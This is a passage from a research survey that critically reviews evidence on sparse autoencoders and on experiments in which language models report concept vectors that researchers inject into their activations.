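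A dictionary may have millions of items, too many for people to read, so researchers automated the reading. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model receives up to 15 texts that strongly activate an item and writes a short description of it. Another copy of the model receives only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the item, and predicts which ones do. The item's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would average 0.5.

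### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a null control to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, much as earlier researchers had done for heat maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, the automated scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for SAEs trained on the original models.

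A random transformer has learned no concepts, but its inputs are structured. If an activation is a sum of a few rare features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same few features in new directions, which an SAE can still separate. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make data look sparser than it was. When they passed structured data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the two outputs with almost equal sparsity. The researchers did not establish which effect matters more in random transformers.

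The items from trained models were, however, more complex and abstract than those from randomly initialized models, especially in later layers. A measure of how many different tokens activate an item captured some of this difference. An item that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned. The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title, which is about the metrics, describes the evidence better, because Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

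### A new seed, a new dictionary

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 items. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each item in one dictionary with an item in the other to maximize total similarity.

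A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in one SAE trained on Pythia had no counterpart in any of the others.

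Some of these orphans had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, although its partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. It may be a real feature that the other SAE missed, but given the results on random transformers, a good description alone isn't enough to establish that.

How much SAEs agree depends heavily on their design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, had found more than 90% of items in common, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty agree more than TopK ones. They also found a problem with another group's apparent success in matching items between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. That group had used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. DeepMind had started every SAE in the collection from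 the same random seed, so some of the agreement probably came from the shared starting point.

#### How much of the disagreement matters

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE's dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar feature. Most features had a match in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and few fell in between. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but these dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and the matching rule was looser.

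Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than made up for the unstable features being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable items are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. If data are spread evenly over a plane, for example, a horizontal and a vertical axis describe them as well as two diagonals do, even though no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one seed, taken as a group, closely approximated those from another. But the shared region had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, or around 450 to 500 of 768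 dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance.

Insufficient training may explain another part of the disagreement. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) tracked SAEs trained on a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average similarity of 0.73.

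Training on more data also increases the share of features that SAEs have in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only a little worse than the reference and often did as well on other standard tests, but it shared only 2% of the reference's features. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. They also proved that two runs will eventually learn the same features if, among other conditions, training finds the best possible dictionary and only one such dictionary exists. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a language model, so the identifiability problem remains.

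### Errors that seemed too harmful

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported a test of how much these errors change GPT-2 small's next-token predictions. He replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, in every layer, and shrinkage did not explain the difference. He called the errors pathological and wrote that he did not know why they occurred.

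*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) traced much of the anomaly to the comparison with random errors. A random error is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model uses only 50 of its 768 dimensions. A random error of length 10 will usually have a length of about 2.6 within those 50 dimensions (10 × √(50/768)), and the rest will have no effect. An SAE learns from real activations, so its error may lie almost entirely in the dimensions the model uses.

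Lee and Heimersheim built a fairer baseline by generating two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones and using the difference between them as the error's direction. On average, these errors did roughly as much damage as the SAE's errors. The two were nearly equal in layer 6, but the results varied considerably in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

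Heimersheim had made the opposite mistake in an earlier study. Its random directions pointed from the current activation towards another one, so every perturbation also removed part of the original activation. This made the random baseline look too harmful and real activations seem more special as targets than they were. That difference nearly disappeared once the researchers stopped subtracting the original activation.

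SAE errors still contain structure that the dictionary has missed. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also mostly made large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones.

Reconstructions nonetheless behaved much like real activations in one test. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations towards different targets in small steps and recorded when the effect on the model grew fastest. This happened after about 41 steps on average when the targets were real activations or their reconstructions, and after about 52 when the targets were random. The word "pathological" was too strong, but the differences between layers are still unexplained.

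### Concepts that only the chat model seemed to have

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024, partly to find out what changes when a developer fine-tunes a base model into a chat model. Each dictionary item has one strength, a, but two directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base has length zero, the item isn't used to rebuild the base model's activations. The crosscoder's dictionary contained a group of such items, and the obvious interpretation was that fine-tuning had created the concepts they represent.

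Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) re-examined this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The original crosscoder had an L1 penalty, which for each item is

penalty = a × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

They identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look new. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 5 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. With a = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, training reduces the lengths to 4.5 and 0, by the same calculation as for an ordinary SAE. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although the base model also has it in a weaker form.

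The other, which they call latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared item with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only item and a separate base-only item for the same concept, each with a direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared item, and splitting the concept produces a spurious "chat-only" feature.

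To test for both, Minder and colleagues took the direction of each supposedly chat-only item and calculated how much of it was needed to fit each model's activations:

ν = best multiple for the base model / best multiple for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its reconstruction error, the part it missed. The concept should show up in the base model's reconstruction error after shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after decoupling, where other items have supplied it.

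A crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 chat-only features. Most failed at least one of the two checks, and some pointed in the same direction as a base-only feature. Another group's independently trained crosscoders had similar problems.

The BatchTopK version does not penalize length. It limits how many features can be active, so splitting a concept takes up two of those slots instead of one. Its chat-only features passed both checks far more often than the original ones did. They included features for false information, questions about the model itself and several kinds of refusal, and they helped explain differences between the two models' predictions. The original group of chat-only features was largely an artifact, but fine-tuning does seem to add some concepts, and BatchTopK is a better way to find them.

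### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues asked more broadly whether the usual tests show that an SAE has found real features. Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, they first made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. Every SAE had the correct number of items and the correct target for how many should be active.

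When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, with a similarity above 0.8 counted as a success. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally look like a reasonable reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. Those low figures are less of a failure than they sound because, at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for half or slightly more of all occurrences. But the three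 designs still missed at least 91% of the features, which is a concern for anyone hoping to find a rare and dangerous one.

For real activations, they compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that were partly random. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder directions stayed random, which fixed the kinds of input each item responds to. The dictionaries had 73,728 items for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, and all of the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 items active at a time.

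| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one item | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test uses the single feature that best separates two groups, such as positive and negative reviews. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps feature strengths between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. On the test of automated descriptions, the SAE that stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

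Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which slightly overstates the result. They use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two designs are equal.

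The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A learned part of that size is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part to 0.31. With this limit, variance explained fell to 0.69, while the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. In the version with a fixed random decoder, the encoder could still learn when each item should respond, which is what the description and probing tests measure.

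One result in their appendix undermines the causal editing test more than the averages do. In Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a fixed random decoder explained none of the variance, and probing with it was no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because the test gave a failed SAE almost the same score as a working one, it cannot show that the working one has found real features.

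The latest version of the paper therefore limits its conclusion to a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and does not reject SAEs themselves. It recommends that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) studied a small network that predicts the volatility of a stock-market fund, a task for which researchers know the relevant financial concepts in advance. The standard procedure found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds. As a control, the researchers compared the effect of patching each feature with that of patching random ones, and only one family stood out, with an effect 4.5 times its baseline. Probes could decode several of the other concepts from the SAE, but the network's predictions did not seem to depend on the corresponding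 features.

### The replication on Llama 3.1

In January 2026 researchers tried to replicate Anthropic's main results using open-source SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic findings that SAEs can extract features with recognisable themes and that amplifying a feature could steer the model's output towards its theme.

The steering was fragile, and its success depended on the layer, the context and how strongly the researchers amplified the feature. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. The researchers concluded that SAEs produce compelling demonstrations in selected cases but are not reliable enough for safety-critical use.

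The replication shows that a striking example of steering is poor evidence of how steering will work in the next case. It used a different model and different SAEs, so it cannot show whether the original results on Claude were equally fragile, and outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights.

### Do they beat simpler methods?

Disputes about true features would matter less if SAEs were clearly useful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post reporting negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announcing that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. The post was more persuasive because seven of the eight people who wrote it had helped build Gemma Scope.

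Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They chose conditions in which ordinary probes struggle and a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help most: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods.

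*AxBench* (2025) tested steering and reached the conclusion in its subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the target concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and one with any rating of 0 gets 0, so a poem steered to include baseball scores 0 if it is gibberish. Asking the model to include the concept worked best.

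Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, arguing that poor labels had hurt the SAEs' results. *AxBench* had relied on descriptions that a language model wrote for each item. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched items to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each item. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these items came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though prompting was still better.

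This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark and its original concepts, while the SAEs were tested on simpler concepts, chosen because an item matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, which better labels should affect most. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for confirming what an item does.

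### What defenders can say

The best reply to the negative results is that they come from testing the wrong thing. If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a method trained on those examples should win. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The improved crosscoder is a good example of discovering unknown concepts, because no one gave it a list of what chat training might add. Kantamneni and colleagues found simple alternatives for some kinds of discovery, but their study was mainly about probing for known concepts.

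Defenders of SAEs can also accept that dictionaries vary, since different ways of dividing the same activation space can each be useful. Paulo and Belrose take roughly this view when they call the items in an SAE's dictionary a pragmatically useful way of dividing up that space. As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled items from many seeds and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality after brief further training.

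### Which claims stand

SAEs find many features whose descriptions predict when they activate, and amplifying some of these features changes a model's output as the description suggests. Several groups have confirmed this on different models. The features that matter most for reconstruction also tend to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, at least in GPT-2. Fine-tuning probably adds some concepts to a chat model, but far fewer of the original crosscoder's candidates are new than first appeared.

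The evidence does not show that an SAE lists a model's features. An SAE can reconstruct activations well, and the descriptions of its latents can score highly, even if it has not recovered the true features. A latent's presence also does not show that the model uses it. An auditor looking for deception can treat a latent that activates on deceptive text as a lead to check with interventions and random controls. Failing to find one is very weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because the feature may be too rare for the SAE to have learned, or an SAE trained with another seed might have found it.

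## 2025 to 2026: Models that report thoughts injected by researchers

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried asking a model about its internal state, which researchers using sparse autoencoders have to infer from the outside. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a Claude model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude sometimes said yes and named the concept, although nothing in the text mentioned or hinted at it. The model had never encountered such interventions in training, and Lindsey could only speculate about the mechanism.

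About a dozen follow-ups had appeared by November 2026. Their conclusions differ on whether the effect occurs in other models, what produces it, and whether "introspection" is the right word for it. Some of the apparent contradictions disappear when these questions are considered separately.

### The experiment

To build the vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. He did this for 50 concepts.

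In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, that he would do so on half of the trials, and that he wanted to know how well it could detect them. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he changed the residual stream at the same layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

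Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers on four criteria: whether the answer was coherent, whether the model described itself as thinking about the concept, whether it claimed to notice an injected thought, and whether it made that claim and then named the right concept. An answer had to meet the first and last criteria to count as a success. The claim had to come before the concept's name because a model that had already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something was pushing it towards bread.

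Lindsey tried four injection strengths and a range of layers, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. With only about ten successes in 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting probably inflates the estimate slightly. Even so, the difference from the zero false detections is far too large to be due to chance.

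He also ran several controls:

- He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often.
- He told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. This removed a possible reason to claim a detection, namely to get a chance to mention bread. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.
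- He injected random directions. These had to be about four times as large to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

The random directions are a lenient comparison, for the same reason as in the tests of SAE errors. The results with reversed concept vectors were more informative. These vectors have no obvious meaning, yet they worked about as well as the originals at a somewhat higher strength, and the words the model then named ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no pattern. This was an early sign that noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities.

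### Does the effect replicate?

Several models with public weights can detect injected thoughts, although they are better at noticing an injection than at naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, Qwen never claimed to detect one in 30 trials, nor did Llama in 50. With an injection, Qwen claimed to detect it in 3.6% to 53.9% of answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of answers and Llama in at most 12.9%. These percentages exclude garbled answers, which strong injections often cause, and the researchers dropped injection strengths at which detection never reached 25%. The rates per trial would be lower, but the models clearly detect some injections.

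In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reproduced the basic pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

The most prominent null result comes from an independent researcher who also tested Llama 3.1 405B. There were no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. Under weak injections the model wrote coherent text with no sign of the concept, while under strong ones it named the concept amid nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's training.

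That conclusion is hard to defend now that Lederman and Mahowald have found the effect in the same model. The null result came from tests of only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, on a version of the model with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which may have disturbed the activations. The choice of layer may matter more, because all the injections in those tests were between layers 70 and 100 of 126, past the middle of the network. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with Llama when they injected concepts in the first third of the network. When they injected past the middle, the model named the right concept in as few as 0.7% of answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce only about three successes, and could easily produce none if the two concepts were harder than average for the model to identify.

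A null result can also come from an injection that is too weak. In *Same size, different mind*, the blogger bamdad reports running 216 trials on each of several sizes of Qwen2.5 model and getting no successes. One was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which others had reported the effect. The controls were clean and the judge worked, but the injections changed next-token predictions hardly more than random directions did (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.012 compared with 0.009). bamdad had taken the injection strength from a study of fluent steering, and it was 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's.

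After a single correction, chosen before looking at any new results, Coder-32B succeeded in 5 of 216 trials, and neither control had any successes. The chat model of the same size claimed to detect an injected thought 47% of the time but never named the right one. Five successes across six concepts are weak evidence of a difference between the two models. The warning about dose applies either way, and anyone reporting a null result should first show that the injection changed the model's predictions.

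### Does injection just make models say yes?

The simplest explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey's factual questions were meant to rule this out, but he counted answers, and a count can miss a large change. If the gap is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the model must choose between the two, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

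Suppose an injection adds 5 to the gap on two questions:

| Question | Gap before | P(yes) before | Gap after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | +1 | 73% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −12 | 0.0006% | −7 | 0.09% |

The first answer changes to "yes" and the second stays "no", although the injection affected both equally. A researcher who counted answers would need more than a thousand trials to see a single "yes" to the second question. Comparing the changes in the gap is a fairer test.

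Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no difference. Their strongest injection in the first layer raised the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. The model appeared to detect the strongest first-layer injection with 97.3% accuracy only because the researchers subtracted its initial preference of −3.96, which favored "no". On average, the model still answered "no" after the injection.

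*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation, 0.999, in the same model, with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the control question. It concludes that the model's "yes" reflects genuine sensitivity to the injection. The correlation better supports the opposite conclusion, because answers to an arithmetic question shift together with answers to the detection question, so the shift is not specific to injected thoughts.

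A study of 14 models with public weights proposed a more precise explanation, a drift towards uncertainty, in which an injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was about to answer. The gap would then move towards zero from either side. A bias towards "yes" would make a model more confident that the Earth is round, while a drift towards uncertainty would make it less confident. Individual models gave mixed results on such reversed questions, but when the researcher plotted all the questions together, large gaps in either direction tended to shrink.

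On average, the detection question moved only 0.01 logits more than the factual ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The average also combines every layer and injection strength. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers Qwen was as ready to say that a thought had been injected into another model as into itself, and that only some layers showed a clear advantage for the question about itself. An average over all layers could easily miss an effect confined to a few.

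Even at the better layers, Qwen sometimes said yes to absurd control questions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often, but part of its detection rate at that setting probably comes from a tendency to agree with odd suggestions.

### Switching the steering off

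Theia Vogel, who had run one of the earliest replications, objected that the 14-model study left the steering on while the model answered. An active "ocean" vector makes the word "ocean" more likely whether or not the model has detected the vector. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, which Vogel published under the name vgel, describes experiments that steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during an opening exchange. She switched the steering off before asking the model about it, so to answer correctly, the model had to use the effects that remained in its stored activations for the earlier text.

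Injecting a "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. Vogel then added an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the same injection raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%. The probability of "yes" on factual questions rose from 0.001% to 0.005%.

Comparing 52 percentage points with 0.004 exaggerates the difference, for the reason given in the worked example. In logits, the detection question moved by about 5.0 and the factual questions by about 1.6. So the factual questions moved, as the critics would expect, but the detection question moved about three times as far.

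Vogel's objection is stronger for naming the injected concept than for detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended Vogel's experiment to nine concepts. With the explanation in the prompt, injections raised the average probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability barely changed on factual questions, but it changed by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, it changed more on the confusing questions than on the detection question. These results are what we would expect if injections caused a drift towards uncertainty.

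The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With the same explanation that helped Qwen, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A prompt that falsely told Qwen the researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as the true explanation.

Their strongest evidence against a general bias is that the model's activations still indicated which concept they had injected. They asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list and read its choice from a layer near the end of the network. With the best of 24 prompts, this choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Neither a preference for "yes" nor general uncertainty would explain this result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's effects may persist even if the model doesn't recognise them as an injection. Their objection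 is reasonable, because the model never picked "cats" or "bread" from the list, although the "cat" vector had produced Vogel's most striking detection result.

### Finding the injection

Another way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to ask the model to choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. In both tasks, accuracy fell to chance when the injection came after the first few layers. An injection at layer 2 may work much like a change to the words themselves, so these results are less relevant to Lindsey's experiment, where the best layer was two thirds of the way through the model.

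Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a stricter version. Their models saw ten labelled tokens and had to give the label of the altered one or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so they needed no judge and the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written. Average accuracy on altered inputs was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. Random directions of the same size produced accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The models' figures somewhat overstate typical accuracy because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some tests. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered inputs.

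The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads to another token, the models most often reported that token instead. Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their normal outputs from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried the position. A uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain these results.

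### A default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), with Lindsey as an adviser, studied how Gemma3-27B answers the original question of whether it detects an injected thought. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a feed-forward layer computes. They found "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no". These are most active when there is no injection and weaken as a concept vector grows in either direction. Earlier layers contain "evidence carriers", hundreds of thousands of features that each respond to some kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress the gates, which removes the default "no".

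When the researchers kept the injection but returned the leading gate features to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In runs without an injection, setting the gates to their injected values made the model claim to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. The role of the evidence carriers is less certain, because individual carriers had little effect.

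The team also tested whether some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. If so, the vectors A − B and B − A could not both trigger detection, because they are exact opposites. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

This circuit and the drift towards uncertainty may not be separate explanations. Many of the gate features are active before or during negative answers of all kinds. If an unusual activation suppresses a general "no" circuit, it will also lower the model's confidence when it answers "no" to factual questions. Measuring the same gates while the model answers whether the Earth is flat would show how far the two explanations differ.

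Models seem to acquire the ability to detect injected thoughts during preference training. Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers had published from each stage of training. The initial model and the version trained to imitate good answers often reported injected thoughts when there were none. The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, the model gave almost no false alarms and still detected some injected thoughts.

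The researchers repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 pairs. The detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. With shuffled preferences the difference was 0.6 points, and with reversed preferences it was −21.8 points. Pairs from any single subject area produced some effect, which suggests the model does not need examples about introspection. It is unknown why comparing answers has this effect.

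Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts. When the team removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A single trained vector improved detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary use may therefore reflect suppressed reports as well as failures to detect.

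### Knowing that, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its output was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced answers related to it.

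The timing fits this account, in which the model first detects a disturbance and only later drifts towards the steered concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the injected concept, for example "Bread". This increased correct naming more than detection and caused no false alarms.

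The 14-model study included a more direct test. Researchers asked each model whether it detected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, and injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that could read the concept from its activations should be more likely to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

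Together with Pearson-Vogel's results, this suggests that information about the concept remains in the activations but usually has little effect on whether the model answers yes. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming depended on largely different layers in Gemma, which supports this interpretation.

### Does it deserve the name introspection?

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model represents the fact that it has a thought about bread, rather than just being more likely to say "bread". The successful trials give good evidence for the first three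 conditions, but Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate the fourth directly.

Singh and colleagues argue that the experiment does not separate awareness of an intervention from a general sensitivity to anything odd. They added a condition in which they changed no activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

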